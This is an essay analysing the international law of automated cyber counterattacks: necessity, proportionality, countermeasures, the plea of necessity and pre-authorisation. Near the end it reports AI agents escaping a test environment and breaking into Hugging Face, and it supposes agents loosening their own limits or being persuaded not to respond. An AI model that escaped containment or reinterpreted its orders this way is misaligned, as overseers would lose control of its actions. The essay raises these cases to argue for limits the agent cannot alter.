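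Baldoni would let governments authorise defensive agents in advance to block connections and isolate systems, but would require government authorisation before an agent entered a third country's infrastructure. C's consent would help A more, because if C had agreed beforehand that A could briefly disable certain kinds of servers on its territory, A would not need to show that C was unwilling or unable to act, so long as A's system stayed within the agreed terms.

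## Necessity and proportionality as tests a machine would have to apply

Even if A were certain that an attack was coming and who was behind it, it would still have to show that force was necessary and proportionate. O'Meara (2025), in *Exploring the Necessity and Proportionality of Self-Defense in the Cyber Context*, writes that even a justified claim of armed attack brings "no automaticity" in the right to answer with force. If A's counterattack starts automatically, A needs some other way to show that it considered both tests.

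### What necessity consists of

Force is necessary only when nothing short of it would work. The alternatives Roscini lists are negotiation, sanctions, police action and, against attacks through networks, technical defences milder than force. A state can skip any alternative that it reasonably expects to fail.

The UN Security Council can also remove the need for force. According to Roscini, any effective Council measure is enough. The Council can't act within a second, but it may act during a longer counterattack.

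States generally expect a victim to demand that the attacker stop, unless a demand would plainly be futile. Roscini concludes that a system with the power to use force must either send the demand itself or leave a person enough time to send it. A system could easily send one, but it would be a mere formality if the attacker had only half a second to comply. The victim could also announce in advance how its system will respond to attacks. That might deter the attacker, but it would not be a demand to stop the attack under way.

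O'Meara adds that attacking the target must serve a defensive purpose, so the target should in principle be the source of the attack. Self-copying programs would normally fail this requirement because nobody can confine them to the attacker's machines. He also treats attribution as part of necessity and notes that this causes difficulties for any automated defence more active than a firewall.

The *Oil Platforms* case shows how a court examines the choice of target. Late in the Iran–Iraq war, the US Navy was escorting merchant ships through the Persian Gulf. On 16 October 1987 a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a US-flagged Kuwaiti tanker, and injured six of its crew. The United States blamed Iran and three days later attacked Iran's Reshadat oil platforms, which it said Iranian forces used to watch and attack shipping. On 14 April 1988 a mine damaged an American frigate and injured ten sailors.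 Four days later, American forces attacked the Salman and Nasr platforms and, in the same operation, destroyed two Iranian frigates and several other vessels and aircraft.

The International Court of Justice (2003) was not satisfied that attacking the platforms had been necessary on either occasion. The United States had repeatedly complained to Iran about mines and attacks on ships, but there was no evidence that it had complained about military activity on the platforms, which did not suggest that it saw a need to attack them. American forces had also hit one platform as a "target of opportunity", without having identified it beforehand as a suitable military target. A software agent that disabled a useful-looking server it happened to find in a foreign network would be open to the same criticism.

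### Responding quickly, and responding in time

Imminence concerns how long before an attack a state may act, and immediacy concerns how long afterwards it may respond. At machine speed both periods can shrink to milliseconds, so the two are easy to confuse.

Immediacy is the more flexible of the two, as the delayed responses over the Falklands and Kuwait showed. According to Roscini, good reasons for delay include identifying the attacker, overcoming distance and trying peaceful means. But once the attack has ended and no other is expected, a late response starts to look like a reprisal.

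A cyberattack may be over in half a second. A counterattack one second later is immediate, but there may be nothing left for it to stop. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice (1986) found the American measures unnecessary because they began several months after El Salvador's government had repulsed the rebels' main offensive in January 1981, by which time El Salvador could deal with the main danger without them. The same reasoning applies to a cyberattack whose danger passes within a second.

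To justify a counterattack at machine speed, a state must therefore point to harm that would have occurred while people were deciding.

### A system that can strike back can usually block

An automated response system detects hostile messages and classifies them as dangerous before it strikes back. If it does so before the damage occurs, it can usually refuse the messages or disconnect the machine receiving them instead. Blocking is also faster and more reliable, because it happens on equipment the defender owns. A counterattack has to cross the network, break into someone else's computer and work at the first attempt. Over 5,000 kilometres of optical fibre, the journey alone takes about 25 milliseconds.

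O'Meara concludes that if passive defences would reliably and completely stop an attack, no forcible response is legally necessary, whether through networks or with missiles. The same is true if active measures short of force would be enough.

A counterattack that disables a server helps only if the attack still depends on that server. It comes too late if the hostile code already has its instructions or runs on a timer. If the attack still needs messages from outside, the defender can usually stop it by blocking them. Disabling the server is therefore useful only in a fairly narrow set of cases, where the attack still needs the server and the defender cannot cut the connection at its own end.

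Suppose hostile code sits in 400 substations owned by dozens of companies. If isolating a substation works 99% of the time, it will fail at about four of them, and isolating all 400 would itself black out the country. Disabling the one server that controls every copy of the code might then be the mildest measure that works. This is probably the strongest case for an automatic counterattack, though it assumes that the attackers have not prepared a second server.

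Repeated waves of attack are a less convincing case for automated response, because officials can use the time between waves to decide unless the waves are seconds apart. Force may still be necessary even if the state has blocked every wave so far. If each wave has a 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 20 does is about 64%. Roberto Ago, who reported on state responsibility for the International Law Commission, accepted that a state suffering successive attacks may respond with a single, much larger action to end them.

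A defender has even less reason to counterattack when the damage is already spreading. A program that copies itself from machine to machine, as NotPetya did, may need no further commands, in which case disabling the server it came from would not stop it. If the server could send a command to stop, destroying it would be a mistake, because the defender would need to take control of it to send that command.

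Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, is more sympathetic to automatic counterattack. He imagines Ruritania launching an all-out cyberattack on Arcadia's power grid. Arcadia may have no time to check whether its firewalls have held, or to consider whether something milder than force would persuade Ruritania to stop. Margulies would let Arcadia rely on a "beta test", an earlier trial of its passive defences and milder countermeasures, and set up its system based on the results. Otherwise, he argues, Arcadia might lose the ability to respond at all.

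He does not extend this to every threat. If Arcadia discovers that Ruritania has emailed malicious software to staff at a power plant, immediate force would be neither necessary nor proportionate, because Arcadia has time to search the plant's network and warn the employees.

The beta test has some basis in law, because states may already act on a reasonable prediction that milder means will fail. But the attacker chooses a method after the test and may choose one that the testers never tried. The results may also count against the state. If the firewalls nearly always held in testing, the counterattack was probably unnecessary. If they often failed, the state knew about a weakness it could have repaired, and it can hardly leave it unrepaired for a year and then claim that it had no milder option.

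### Matching the harm, or stopping the attack

Lawyers read proportionality in two ways. On the matching reading, a state compares the harm done by its response with the harm it suffered. On the purpose reading, which Roscini describes as the mainstream one, it compares the response with what stopping the attack requires. The two readings often give different answers:

| Situation | Matching reading | Purpose reading |
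|---|---|---|
| An attack has blacked out a city, and switching off one server would end it | Allows harm equal to the blackout | Allows only switching off the server |
| An attack has wrecked one transformer, more will follow, and only destroying a control centre would stop it | Forbids destroying the centre | May allow it |
| An attack is about to begin and has done no harm yet | Allows no force, unless the state counts expected harm | Allows what is needed to prevent the attack |
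| An attack has ended and no other is likely | Allows equal harm in return | Allows no force |

The Court has used language that supports each reading. In *Oil Platforms* it compared the two sides' losses. One American warship had been severely damaged, with no deaths, and the United States responded by destroying two frigates, along with other vessels and aircraft, and attacking the platforms. The Court held this response disproportionate, but said that the smaller attack of October 1987 might have been proportionate had it been necessary.

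The Court considered both amount and purpose in *Nicaragua*. The United States had mined Nicaraguan ports and attacked ports, oil installations and a naval base. The Court compared amounts when it held that these acts could not have been proportionate to whatever aid El Salvador's rebels had received from Nicaragua. It also objected that the American response continued long after anyone could reasonably suppose that Nicaragua was carrying out an armed attack. This objection concerns purpose, because a response cannot stop an attack that has already ended.

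Roscini prefers the purpose reading because strict matching could deprive a state of its only effective defence. He also cites the Court's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, which did not rule out their use when a state's survival is at stake. He would keep the comparison of harm as a check, because a response far more destructive than the attack suggests that the state has aims beyond self-defence.

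The matching reading is easier to encode. Roscini concedes in a footnote that an algorithm's difficulty in weighing different values would matter less under this reading. A program could estimate how many customers on each side would lose power, for how long and at what cost, and refuse any response above a set ratio. But it would permit revenge for an attack that was already over, and it would allow only a small response from a state that had blocked most of an attack, even if the attacker was about to try again.

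The purpose reading avoids those errors, but it requires the program to find the least harmful response that would work, and effectiveness is a matter of degree. Suppose switching off one server has an 80% chance of ending an attack, while switching off the whole data centre has a 95% chance but takes 300 unrelated businesses offline. The legal test does not specify how much disruption A may cause abroad to raise its chance of ending the attack by 15 percentage points.

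Margulies combines the two readings and allows for error. He argues that nobody can match harm exactly in connected networks, so a state that may not exceed the total harm the attacker caused will in practice have to stay below it, which leaves the attacker ahead. He would give the victim a "margin of appreciation", a degree of deference borrowed from human rights cases and the law of countermeasures. After a series of small attacks, the victim could add up their effects and respond with somewhat more force than the total, if the excess was reasonable.

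He illustrates the limits with an attack that damages machinery at one Arcadian defence plant. Arcadia could respond by attacking the control systems of several Ruritanian defence plants or by causing a limited, temporary power cut, but it could not destroy Ruritania's whole grid.

The example allows too much force. Damaging several factories would not obviously stop an attack on Arcadia's plant, and Margulies justifies the response partly by the need to deter further attacks. Ago held that the only lawful aim is to repel the attack, and Roscini rules out broad deterrence as well as punishment. The margin is also hard to reconcile with *Oil Platforms*, in which the Court refused to allow any discretion over necessity. If two automated systems each treated the other side as the attacker and responded with 10% more force than the last response, the force used would more than double within eight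 responses.

### Harm beyond the target

Under either reading, a state has to consider more than the damage to its target. O'Meara includes harm to civilians and to the interests of other states, and thinks the indirect effects of a cyber operation may matter more than the direct ones. Armed forces send messages through the same cables, satellites and routers as hospitals and shipping companies, and a defender may not be able to predict the route its code will take. In Margulies's example, people in a third country, Pacifica, rely on servers in Ruritania, so a response aimed only at Ruritania harms them too.

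O'Meara concludes that if a state can't estimate the harm a tool may do, proportionality may rule the tool out. That standard is hard for an automatic counterattack to meet, because the system may have no time to find out who else depends on the server it targets. The system could consult a map of foreign networks prepared in advance, but the state would have to update the map constantly because servers change hands and gain new users.

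Margulies would require four precautions: such mapping where feasible, using several systems to check one another, helping to repair damage to third countries, and regularly reviewing how the software performs. He acknowledges that making this duty of care a substantive rule of self-defence is a proposal to change the law, though he thinks evidence of care already helps a state defend its conduct.

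The repair duty is attractive because a state can carry it out after a fast response. The drawback of mapping is that A may have to break into B's servers to learn what they do, which would leave B wondering whether A is planning an attack. B's own automated system might then respond to what A meant as a precaution.

The Court also refused in *Oil Platforms* to judge the platform attacks of April 1988 apart from the larger operation they were part of. A system that approves each response separately could therefore allow a disproportionate operation even if every approval looked sensible. Twenty small shutdowns, for example, may together cripple a country's hospitals. The system would need a running total that included what the navy, the intelligence services and any allies were doing at the same time, and some of them may be unwilling to share that information.

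O'Meara advises defenders to limit their first response until they understand the full threat. Margulies fears that waiting even minutes could leave a country's critical infrastructure defenseless. Both are right about some attacks, but O'Meara's advice is better suited to the first second of an attack, when a system has the least information about its scale. Margulies's grid example assumes that the defending state already knows the attack is all-out.

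### Whether "reasonable" and "excessive" can become code

Roscini's doubts about turning "reasonable" into code apply equally to "excessive", the word on which proportionality depends. To classify a response as excessive, a program would have to compare unlike things, such as the need to stop an attack and the suffering that stopping it would cause. Roscini also fears that decisions based on statistical correlations would be less reasonable than those based on human experience and empathy.

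He nevertheless grants AI considerable benefits:

- It could estimate whether measures short of force would be enough, using diplomatic messages, military data and simulated crises.
- It could estimate whether an attacker will strike again, somewhat as software used by American courts estimates whether a defendant will reoffend.
- It could suggest targets and predict casualties, damage to infrastructure and harm to the environment.
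- It could react quickly, without pride or anger.

A state must judge necessity and proportionality on the information reasonably available to it. Roscini expects AI to raise that standard by making more information available. A government that had a good damage-prediction model and did not consult it might have trouble defending the result.

Current AI models ease the coding problem, because they can apply a vague standard without anyone reducing it to a formula. The larger problem is checking their answers, because few courts have ruled on necessity and proportionality. The International Court of Justice rejected the claim of self-defence in *Nicaragua*, *Oil Platforms*, and Congo's case against Uganda, and those judgments contain much about what is unlawful but very little about how much force is acceptable.

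Speed is a further obstacle, because a model that works through the arguments typically needs seconds or minutes, while software that can respond in a millisecond is usually much simpler. The slower model could help officials write the rules for the faster software, but it could not assess a particular attack before the response began.

### Whether the tests continue after the first response

Roscini maintains that necessity and proportionality apply for as long as a state uses force in self-defence. A response that was lawful on Monday may be excessive by Friday if the attacker has withdrawn or a milder measure has become available.

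The American government disagrees. In *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (April 2026), Reed Rubinstein, the State Department's legal adviser, defended the war against Iran and wrote that in an ongoing armed conflict there is "no requirement to continually reassess" necessity and proportionality. He relied on a 2016 speech by his predecessor Brian Egan. As a fallback, Rubinstein argued that the scale of the Iranian threat satisfied both tests, and that a state facing continued attacks may use enough force to end the conflict decisively.

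In Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"* (2026), Brian Finucane points out that Egan claimed only that a state which has lawfully begun to defend itself need not decide again, before each action, whether an attack is *imminent*. An American policy document from the same year said that necessity and proportionality still limit self-defence in an ongoing conflict when force could affect other states' rights. Finucane adds that an armed conflict may legally begin with the capture of one soldier, so on Rubinstein's view a very small incident could remove both tests.

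Rubinstein could have found better support in Yoram Dinstein, who holds that once self-defence takes the form of war, a state may fight until its enemy is totally defeated. But this is hard to reconcile with *Nicaragua*, where the Court counted the length of the American response against it. The word "continually" does make the duty sound more onerous than it needs to be. A general who can't reconsider the whole war before every shot can still do so when the facts change.

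Software could check the facts far more often than a general could. On Rubinstein's view, however, once one response had been lawful, A's system could keep attacking B for the rest of the conflict without applying the necessity or proportionality test again. If the duty to apply these tests continues, the system needs stop conditions, including the end of the attack, the discovery of a mistake, effective action by the Security Council and the appearance of a workable alternative to force.

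The end of an attack can be hard to detect. If the hostile server goes silent, the attackers may have given up or moved to another server. A cautious designer would therefore make the response expire after a fixed time unless a person renewed it, so that it would stop if no one could tell whether the attack was over.

Roscini also insists that a person must be able to interrupt the response. No one can do so if the response is over in a millisecond, or if the software is running on a foreign machine that commands cannot reach. The US Army wants ECHOTRIBBLE to work on systems with no outside connection, where an agent would have to carry its own time limit. The person also needs the authority to stop the response and enough information to know when to do so. Such control is much easier to keep over a response that blocks a server for ten minutes than over one that erases its disks.

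### The tests applied to A's grid

Isolating the substation needs no justification as self-defence, but it may make the other two responses unnecessary. Blocking traffic from the server in C at every connection in the grid is a milder step that may have the same effect.

Disabling the server might still be necessary if copies of the code across the grid could reach it by routes that A could not block in time. Even then, the server would need to stay down only until A's engineers had found and isolated the copies. If that took ten minutes, a ten-minute shutdown would be much easier to defend than wiping the server. A would still have to count the harm to anyone else who used the server.

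Damaging B's control network would be much harder to justify. If the code takes its orders from the server in C, damaging B's network would not stop orders B had already sent there. It might prevent a later wave, but A would then probably have time to demand that B stop, go to the Security Council and let its own ministers decide. The matching reading might still allow the strike if it did less damage than B's attack on the grid, even though it protected nobody.

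As in *Oil Platforms*, a court could also doubt that A saw any need to attack this network if A had known for months that B was using the network against it and had never complained. A might understandably have stayed silent to avoid revealing how it knew, but it would have difficulty proving that without giving away the secret.

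## Automated responses that fall short of force

A state targeted by a cyber operation usually has no right to respond with force. Stroppa found in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations* that no government or international organisation had publicly called any cyber operation an armed attack, not even Stuxnet. Defence systems mostly detect spying, theft and short disruptions. A state that wants software to respond to these outside its own network usually needs a legal ground other than self-defence.

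### Responses that need no excuse

Haataja finds nothing in international law that prohibits a state from automatically blocking foreign traffic, because the effects stay on equipment that the state controls. He applies the same reasoning to software that protects a state's own ships and drones off another country's coast. The reasoning is weaker for a shared power grid, where isolating a substation may disturb a neighbour's supply.

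A state may also take unfriendly but lawful measures, which lawyers call retorsion. Albania did this in 2022 when it broke off diplomatic relations with Iran after a cyberattack on Albanian government systems. Software can carry out milder measures, such as warning the intruder, slowing the connection, or leading the intruder to a decoy computer where analysts can watch. The state does not have to prove who is responsible or show that anyone broke the law, and no rule of proportionality applies. If the system slows a harmless university's connection by mistake, the university has a grievance, but the state has probably not violated international law.

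It is hard to tell where retorsion ends. Stroppa warns that breaking into an attacker's system to gather information stops being lawful if it damages data there. She suggests that software might enter the attacker's network, do nothing further, and leave officials to decide what comes next. But Haataja reads the French and Iranian positions as treating any unauthorised entry as a violation of sovereignty, whereas New Zealand does not object to every intrusion. Stroppa's example is therefore lawful only in the view of some governments, so it is a poor candidate for full automation.

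### Countermeasures

In law, a countermeasure is an act short of force that would normally be unlawful, which a state takes to make another state stop its own unlawful act or repair the damage. Engineers use the word more broadly, for almost any defence. The legal conditions for countermeasures come from articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but Schmitt (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention*, considers them a reliable restatement of customary law.

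A countermeasure may target something other than the computers behind the attack, and it does not have to involve computers at all. If State B is disrupting State A's ports through the ports' software, State A might suspend landing rights that it owes State B's airline under a treaty. The Government of Japan accepts that a countermeasure may use different means from the original wrong.

| Condition | What it requires | Can a system meet it in milliseconds? |
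|---|---|---|
| A prior wrong | The other state has already broken an obligation; an expected breach is not enough | Partly. Software can detect an intrusion, but states disagree about which intrusions are unlawful |
| A responsible state | The wrong is legally that state's | Rarely, since the evidence is mostly outside the network |
| A call to stop | The victim calls on the other state to meet its obligations | Yes, if it knows which state to address |
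| Notice and an offer to negotiate | The victim announces its decision and offers talks, unless it must act urgently to preserve its rights | It can send a notice, but talks take longer |
| Proportionality | The response is "commensurate with the injury suffered", given the gravity of the wrong and the rights at stake | Partly. It can limit the size and length of a response, but may not see all the harm |
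| Reversibility | The victim chooses, as far as possible, a measure it can undo | Yes, by suspending a service instead of wiping it |
| An end point | The measure stops once the other state complies | Yes, if compliance shows up in the traffic; otherwise a timer helps |
| No force | The measure stays below the use of force | Only if it can predict physical effects |

Proportionality is easier to automate here than in self-defence, because the assessment properly starts from the injury suffered. Stroppa quotes a description of the rule as prohibiting excess without requiring mathematical equality, so a cautious designer could cap the response well below the injury. The program would still have to weigh the rights at stake, which have no common unit.

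Stroppa and Schmitt disagree about warnings. The Commission's exception for urgent cases covers notice and the offer to negotiate, but not the call to stop. Stroppa infers that an automated system might have to make that call even in an emergency. Schmitt points out that France, the Netherlands and the United States reject a duty to give notice when notice would make the measure less likely to work, and that Britain objects to revealing sensitive capabilities. Schmitt would accept a response without notice if the state could argue convincingly that it had to act without giving it.

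Stroppa has the better reading of the text, but a state can often meet its requirement before the emergency. If A's analysts find B's code in the grid in March, A can call on B to remove it then, so B will have had warning before a response in April. But this also tells B that A has found the code. Stroppa also notes that a state must judge urgency case by case, which counts against a program that treats every intrusion as urgent.

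Misattribution is the greatest danger. According to the Commission's commentary, a state that takes countermeasures "acts at its peril". If state A's system disrupts state B's networks and the intruder turns out to be someone else, A has committed an unlawful act, and B may be entitled to take countermeasures against A. Most of the Tallinn Manual's experts agreed, although some would have excused an honest and reasonable mistake.

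The experts were more forgiving of mistakes in self-defence than in countermeasures, because failing to answer an armed attack can be disastrous. Oddly, this means a state that fires a missile at the wrong country may have a better excuse than one that shuts down the wrong server to stop a theft. Schmitt defends the strict rule for countermeasures because, he argues, the victim of a mistake would otherwise bear the loss and have no claim to reparations. He adds that the less control a state keeps over an operation, the more sense it makes for that state to carry the risk.

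### The plea of necessity

The plea of necessity excuses a breach when it is "the only way" for a state to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. The breach must not seriously impair an essential interest of the state whose rights it infringes, or of the international community as a whole. A state cannot use the plea if it contributed to the situation, or if the obligation it wants to breach excludes the plea. *The Plea of Necessity* (Arimatsu and Schmitt, 2021) calls it an "oft overlooked" response to hostile cyber operations, and only a few governments mention it in their published positions.

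The plea of necessity is attractive for automated defence because it does not require attribution. A state taking a countermeasure has to know who committed the wrong it is responding to. With necessity, it responds to a danger, which could come from a flood, a criminal or an escaped AI agent whose owner nobody has identified. The plea can also excuse a breach of the rights of a state that did nothing wrong. Schmitt thinks this makes a response less likely to be unlawful merely because its effects spill over into a third country.

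The other conditions are strict, though. Schmitt stresses that the test is whether the interest is essential, not whether the infrastructure is, so software that detects an intruder in a nuclear plant's network must also determine whether the intruder has reached the reactor controls or only the canteen's ordering system. The Commission's commentary requires the peril to be "objectively established", not merely feared as possible. The state may rely on the evidence reasonably available at the time, so it need not be certain about the future, but a suspicious message will seldom be enough.

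"The only way" is stricter than the test in self-defence, which lets a state skip alternatives it reasonably expects to fail. The plea fails if any other lawful means would protect the interest, even a more expensive or less convenient one. A state might therefore have to accept a local power cut rather than disable a foreign server.

The rule on contributing to the danger may cause problems for intelligence agencies, which sometimes leave an intruder's code in place to learn from it. If the code then threatens the grid, other states could argue that the victim helped to create the emergency. A program that monitors only the traffic would have no record of the decision to leave the code in place.

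France goes further and treats invoking the plea as a political decision that the government must make case by case. If that is right, no improvement in software would allow a system to invoke it alone. The Commission did not specify in its articles who must decide, so other governments need not agree. France also insists that action under the plea be peaceful. The Tallinn experts could not agree on this, and the Commission left it open.

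### What Stroppa, Schmitt and Haataja conclude

Stroppa concludes that retorsion is the only response states can leave to software without a person involved, and that they should be cautious even then. She thinks autonomous systems lack the situational awareness and judgement needed for self-defence, countermeasures and the plea of necessity, where the kind of act must be identified and the extent of the permitted response determined. Advances in AI have made part of this argument outdated, but even a better model would not settle which interests a country considers essential.

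Schmitt is less concerned about automated responses. He finds that autonomy creates "dilemmas of fact, not law", because the same rules apply whether a person or a program acts. He leaves room for automated countermeasures and for careful use of the plea of necessity. Most of what Stroppa writes is compatible with this, because Schmitt mainly asks whether the rules can govern autonomous software. Stroppa asks whether the software can follow those rules, which a government needs to know before buying such a system. The answer will change as the software changes.

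Haataja concentrates on sovereignty, intervention and force, and does not examine countermeasures or the plea of necessity in detail. He imagines a defensive AI system called Chaos that traces an attack to its source and can then disrupt the computers there. Few governments would object to the tracing. Disruption would be more likely to violate sovereignty, and the system's unpredictable behaviour would not excuse the violation.

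Haataja also thinks it is easier to keep a planned offensive operation within the law than an automatic counterattack. The planners of an offensive operation usually know their target and can predict the effects, whereas a defensive system has to respond to whatever computer the attacker chose to use. Knowing the effects lets lawyers assess the operation beforehand, though it doesn't make the operation lawful. He recommends limits on how far such software can spread and how long it lasts, for instance by making it erase itself.

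### Approval rules in Japan and the United States

In May 2025 Japan passed two laws on what it calls active cyber defence. Since 1 October 2026 its police and Self-Defence Forces have been able to enter servers used for attacks and disable them before any damage occurs. The broadcaster TV Asahi, in *「能動的サイバー防御」きょう開始* (2026), quoted a senior administration figure who compared this to the ability to strike enemy bases.

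Yamaguchi, a researcher at Japan's defence ministry, explains in *「能動的サイバー防御」導入と国際法上の評価* (2025) that Japan's active cyber defence scheme does not rely on self-defence. He thinks Japan could justify entering a foreign server as a countermeasure or under the plea of necessity. Kurosaki, in *The International Legal Framework for Japan's Active Cyber Defense* (2023), supports having such a justification ready because it is hard to predict when another country will consider an operation a violation. A countermeasure must wait for a breach, and Japan intends to act before damage occurs, so the plea of necessity will sometimes fit better.

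Several people have to agree before Japan acts. Under Act No. 43 of 2025, the head of the National Police Agency designates officers with the necessary knowledge and skill. An independent commission must approve their measures in advance, as Security Affairs' *Japan passed a law allowing preemptive offensive cyber actions* reported. If there is no time to obtain approval, officers may act without it but must then notify the commission promptly. The police must also consult the foreign minister if the target computer is abroad.

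The National Security Council discusses the overall policy for a response. In its guidelines of December 2025, *アクセス・無害化措置の運用に関する指針*, it expects many operations to take place abroad, because nearly all attacks on Japan originate overseas. In the typical case the guidelines describe, a particular attacker repeatedly targets particular organisations with the same methods or infrastructure. Such a campaign gives officials time to deliberate. The exception for urgent cases is faster, but it waives only the commission's approval. The officer must still decide, so the exception does not authorise a counterattack at machine speed.

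Japan will also lack some of its intended evidence at first. According to Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026), the government's power to collect communications data begins on 23 November 2027, more than a year after its power to disable servers. Yamaguchi recommends preparing graduated response plans, testing tools to check that their effects stay within the intended limits, and publishing enough information to persuade other countries that an operation was justified.

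The United States has set a stricter rule for private companies. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a presidential memorandum from August, lets vetted American companies use computer networks to spy on and disrupt foreign criminal groups. The programme's two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, must review every proposed operation and approve it in writing before the company acts. They may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to amount to a use of force.

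The memorandum's public text has no exception for emergencies, although there is a classified annex. A company that discovers an imminent attack on critical infrastructure must notify the government, and a company whose operation exceeds its approved limits must stop. The memorandum encourages officials to automate parts of the programme, so software might prepare the paperwork, but it cannot replace the written approval.

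Under the memorandum, officials must assume that a foreign group is neither part of a government nor wholly under its direction unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. That spares them the difficult task of attributing the group's conduct to a state, but countermeasures are available only against states. If the group is independent, the United States would generally need to obtain the host country's consent, plead necessity, or argue that the operation broke no rule.

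### Disabling the server in State C

Blocking the server's messages at A's own connections requires no legal justification. Disabling the server might not require one either, if the shutdown is neither force nor coercion and A shares Britain's view that sovereignty is not a separate rule in cyberspace. But A could not then easily claim that B's code violates A's sovereignty. Treating sovereignty as a separate rule gives a government more grounds for countermeasures, but it also means that more of the government's own operations need justifying.

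If the shutdown does violate C's sovereignty, A cannot excuse it as a countermeasure, because A's complaint is against B and C has done nothing wrong. Schmitt considers almost the same case, in which one state's countermeasure against another also affects a third, and concludes that the violation against the third state is not excused. A's justification is weak even against B, because on the earlier estimate of a 67% chance that B is responsible, A would be acting against the wrong state about one time in three.

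The plea of necessity suits the facts better, because A can invoke it without showing that B was responsible. A would have to show that the code threatened something like the national electricity supply, since the loss of one substation probably isn't grave enough, and that no other lawful response would work. If isolating the substation would prevent the damage, the plea fails, even if doing so causes an inconvenient local power cut. The plea becomes plausible if copies of the code are spread across the grid and A can stop them only by blacking out the country.

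A's system would still need to identify who else uses the server. A ten-minute interruption to a shop's website does not seriously impair an essential interest of C, but the same interruption to an emergency telephone service might. Even if the plea succeeds, A may still owe C compensation for the damage.

It may be easier for A to ask the hosting company to stop the server. Baldoni points out that a company hosting an AI agent may be able to suspend it or revoke its access directly. The company that runs the data centre in C could do much the same to the server. If A had arranged this with large hosting companies beforehand, its system could automatically send a request, and the host's software might act on it within seconds. A would not have to break into anything. A state that could have made such an arrangement will find it harder to argue that a counterattack was the only way to stop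 the server.

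## Deciding in advance, and answering for a machine's mistake

An agreement with a hosting company is one way to prepare for an attack that may be over in half a second. A government can also decide beforehand when its own system may counterattack. People can make decisions about a machine-speed response only through such pre-authorisation, so it matters a great deal whether a decision made months earlier can justify the use of force.

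### The argument against delegation

Critics of automated force want a person to make the decision. Their legal argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Self-defence is lawful only if someone has judged that force is necessary and proportionate in the circumstances of the particular attack.
2. Only people can make that judgement for a state, acting as its organs, such as ministers or commanders.
3. A machine's output is not a judgement of that kind.
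4. When a machine counterattacks before anyone has considered the attack, nobody has made the judgement, so the counterattack is unlawful.

Webster's letter supports requiring a judgement in each case, but this requirement goes slightly beyond the law. The Charter and customary law limit the force a state may use, but contain very little about how it must decide. A general who tossed a coin, and happened to repel a real invasion with no more force than necessary, would be reckless but would not break the rules on self-defence. Judging each case matters mainly because a state that doesn't will comply with those rules only by luck.

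Kleczkowska (2023), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Right to Self-Defence*, doubts that a machine can judge at all, because she thinks applying necessity and proportionality may take experience, emotion and morality, which machines may never acquire. Many of the expert opinions she cites date from 2014 to 2016, before most of the recent progress in AI. But a judgement needs legal authority as well as ability to count. A minister's decision to use force is the state's decision because the state's law gives ministers that power. An adviser without that power cannot make the decision for the minister, however capable, and the same is true of a model.

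The argument is weakest at its last step, which assumes that the judgement has to come after the attack has started.

### The reply from rules of engagement

Armed forces already act on decisions that others made beforehand. Their rules of engagement, the orders that tell them when they may fire, might let a ship's captain shoot at an aircraft that has locked its targeting radar onto the ship. The government has authorised the shot through those rules, even though no minister approves it at the time. Supporters of automation argue that software can work the same way. Officials would set the conditions that make force necessary and proportionate, and the machine would check whether those conditions are present.

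Despite her doubts about machine judgement, Kleczkowska accepts much of this. She divides human control into three phases. During development, people set the system's goals, decide what it may recognise as a target and test it in realistic conditions. During deployment, an operator decides whether to switch it on at a particular time and place. In the third phase, the system operates alone. She regards development and deployment as decisive for legality because everything the machine does follows from them. In her account, the machine detects things that match criteria people gave it, so it doesn't really "select" targets. A supervisor added at the end could do little to correct bad decisions made earlier.

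This is a very good description of a gun that fires at fast objects on a collision course, but it fits an AI agent less well, because people may give an agent only a goal, such as stopping an attack, and leave it to work out the steps.

The comparison with rules of engagement also leaves out the captain's judgement. Such rules usually permit force without ordering it, so the person applying them can hold fire when something looks wrong. Leys recalls a Soviet submarine that had authority to use its nuclear torpedoes without asking Moscow during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Its second-in-command refused his consent because he didn't believe the Americans were attacking. In an automated system, pre-authorisation works as an instruction to use force unless the designers build in a way to withhold it.

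### Foreseen, unforeseen and faked attacks

Pre-authorisation works best against an attack that officials expected. Suppose that in March A's ministers approve a rule for the code in the power grid. The rule lets the system disable the server in C for ten minutes if the code receives a component that matches a known destructive program and isolation fails at more than three substations. Engineers have checked who else uses the server, lawyers have examined the plan, and ministers have compared the harms, so the decision has received more thought than most commanders can give one under fire.

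Even a good decision goes out of date. By June a clinic may have rented space on the server, or A and B may have opened talks. Leys compares the problem to the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought in January 1815 because they had not heard that negotiators in Europe had signed a peace treaty two weeks earlier. He imagines a torpedo-launching mine that loses contact with its commanders before a ceasefire and attacks a warship after it. An expiry date would reduce this risk. If the authority lapses after 30 days unless ministers recheck the facts and renew it, the system never relies on facts more than 30 days old.

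Unforeseen situations are harder to handle. Kleczkowska concedes that designers cannot anticipate them all and that an automated response may therefore be unnecessary or disproportionate. A cautious designer would forbid the system to use force unless the listed conditions are present. The system would then respond to an unfamiliar attack only with a mild measure, such as isolation. A might suffer damage it could have prevented, but it would not attack anyone by mistake.

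That precaution fails when an event nobody foresaw meets the conditions on the list. An AI agent that had escaped from a laboratory test might deliver exactly the component the ministers had in mind, and the rule would apply even though B had done nothing. A capable model might detect that the agent's behaviour didn't look like B's, but the ministers would have to let it decide what to do about such oddities. Looser rules cope better with surprises than narrow ones, but they leave more of the decision to the machine.

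States could avoid much of this difficulty by giving the model discretion only to withhold force. Ministers would still have approved every kind of case in which the system may use it. However, an enemy could try to persuade the model not to respond to a real attack.

All of this assumes that the system keeps to its limits, which an AI agent might not do. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, for example, had first escaped their test environment. An agent might also read a routine instruction as permission to loosen its limits. Simple rule-based software can't reinterpret its orders this way, which is a good reason to put the legal limits in a separate program that the agent can't alter.

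An enemy who learns the conditions can also meet them on purpose. In one of Leys's examples, someone puts a radar on the roof of a school so that a drone built to destroy radars will hit the school. Deeks (2020), in *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?*, warns that a third state could set two rivals' systems against each other, for instance by copying one rival's tools and planting them in the other's grid.

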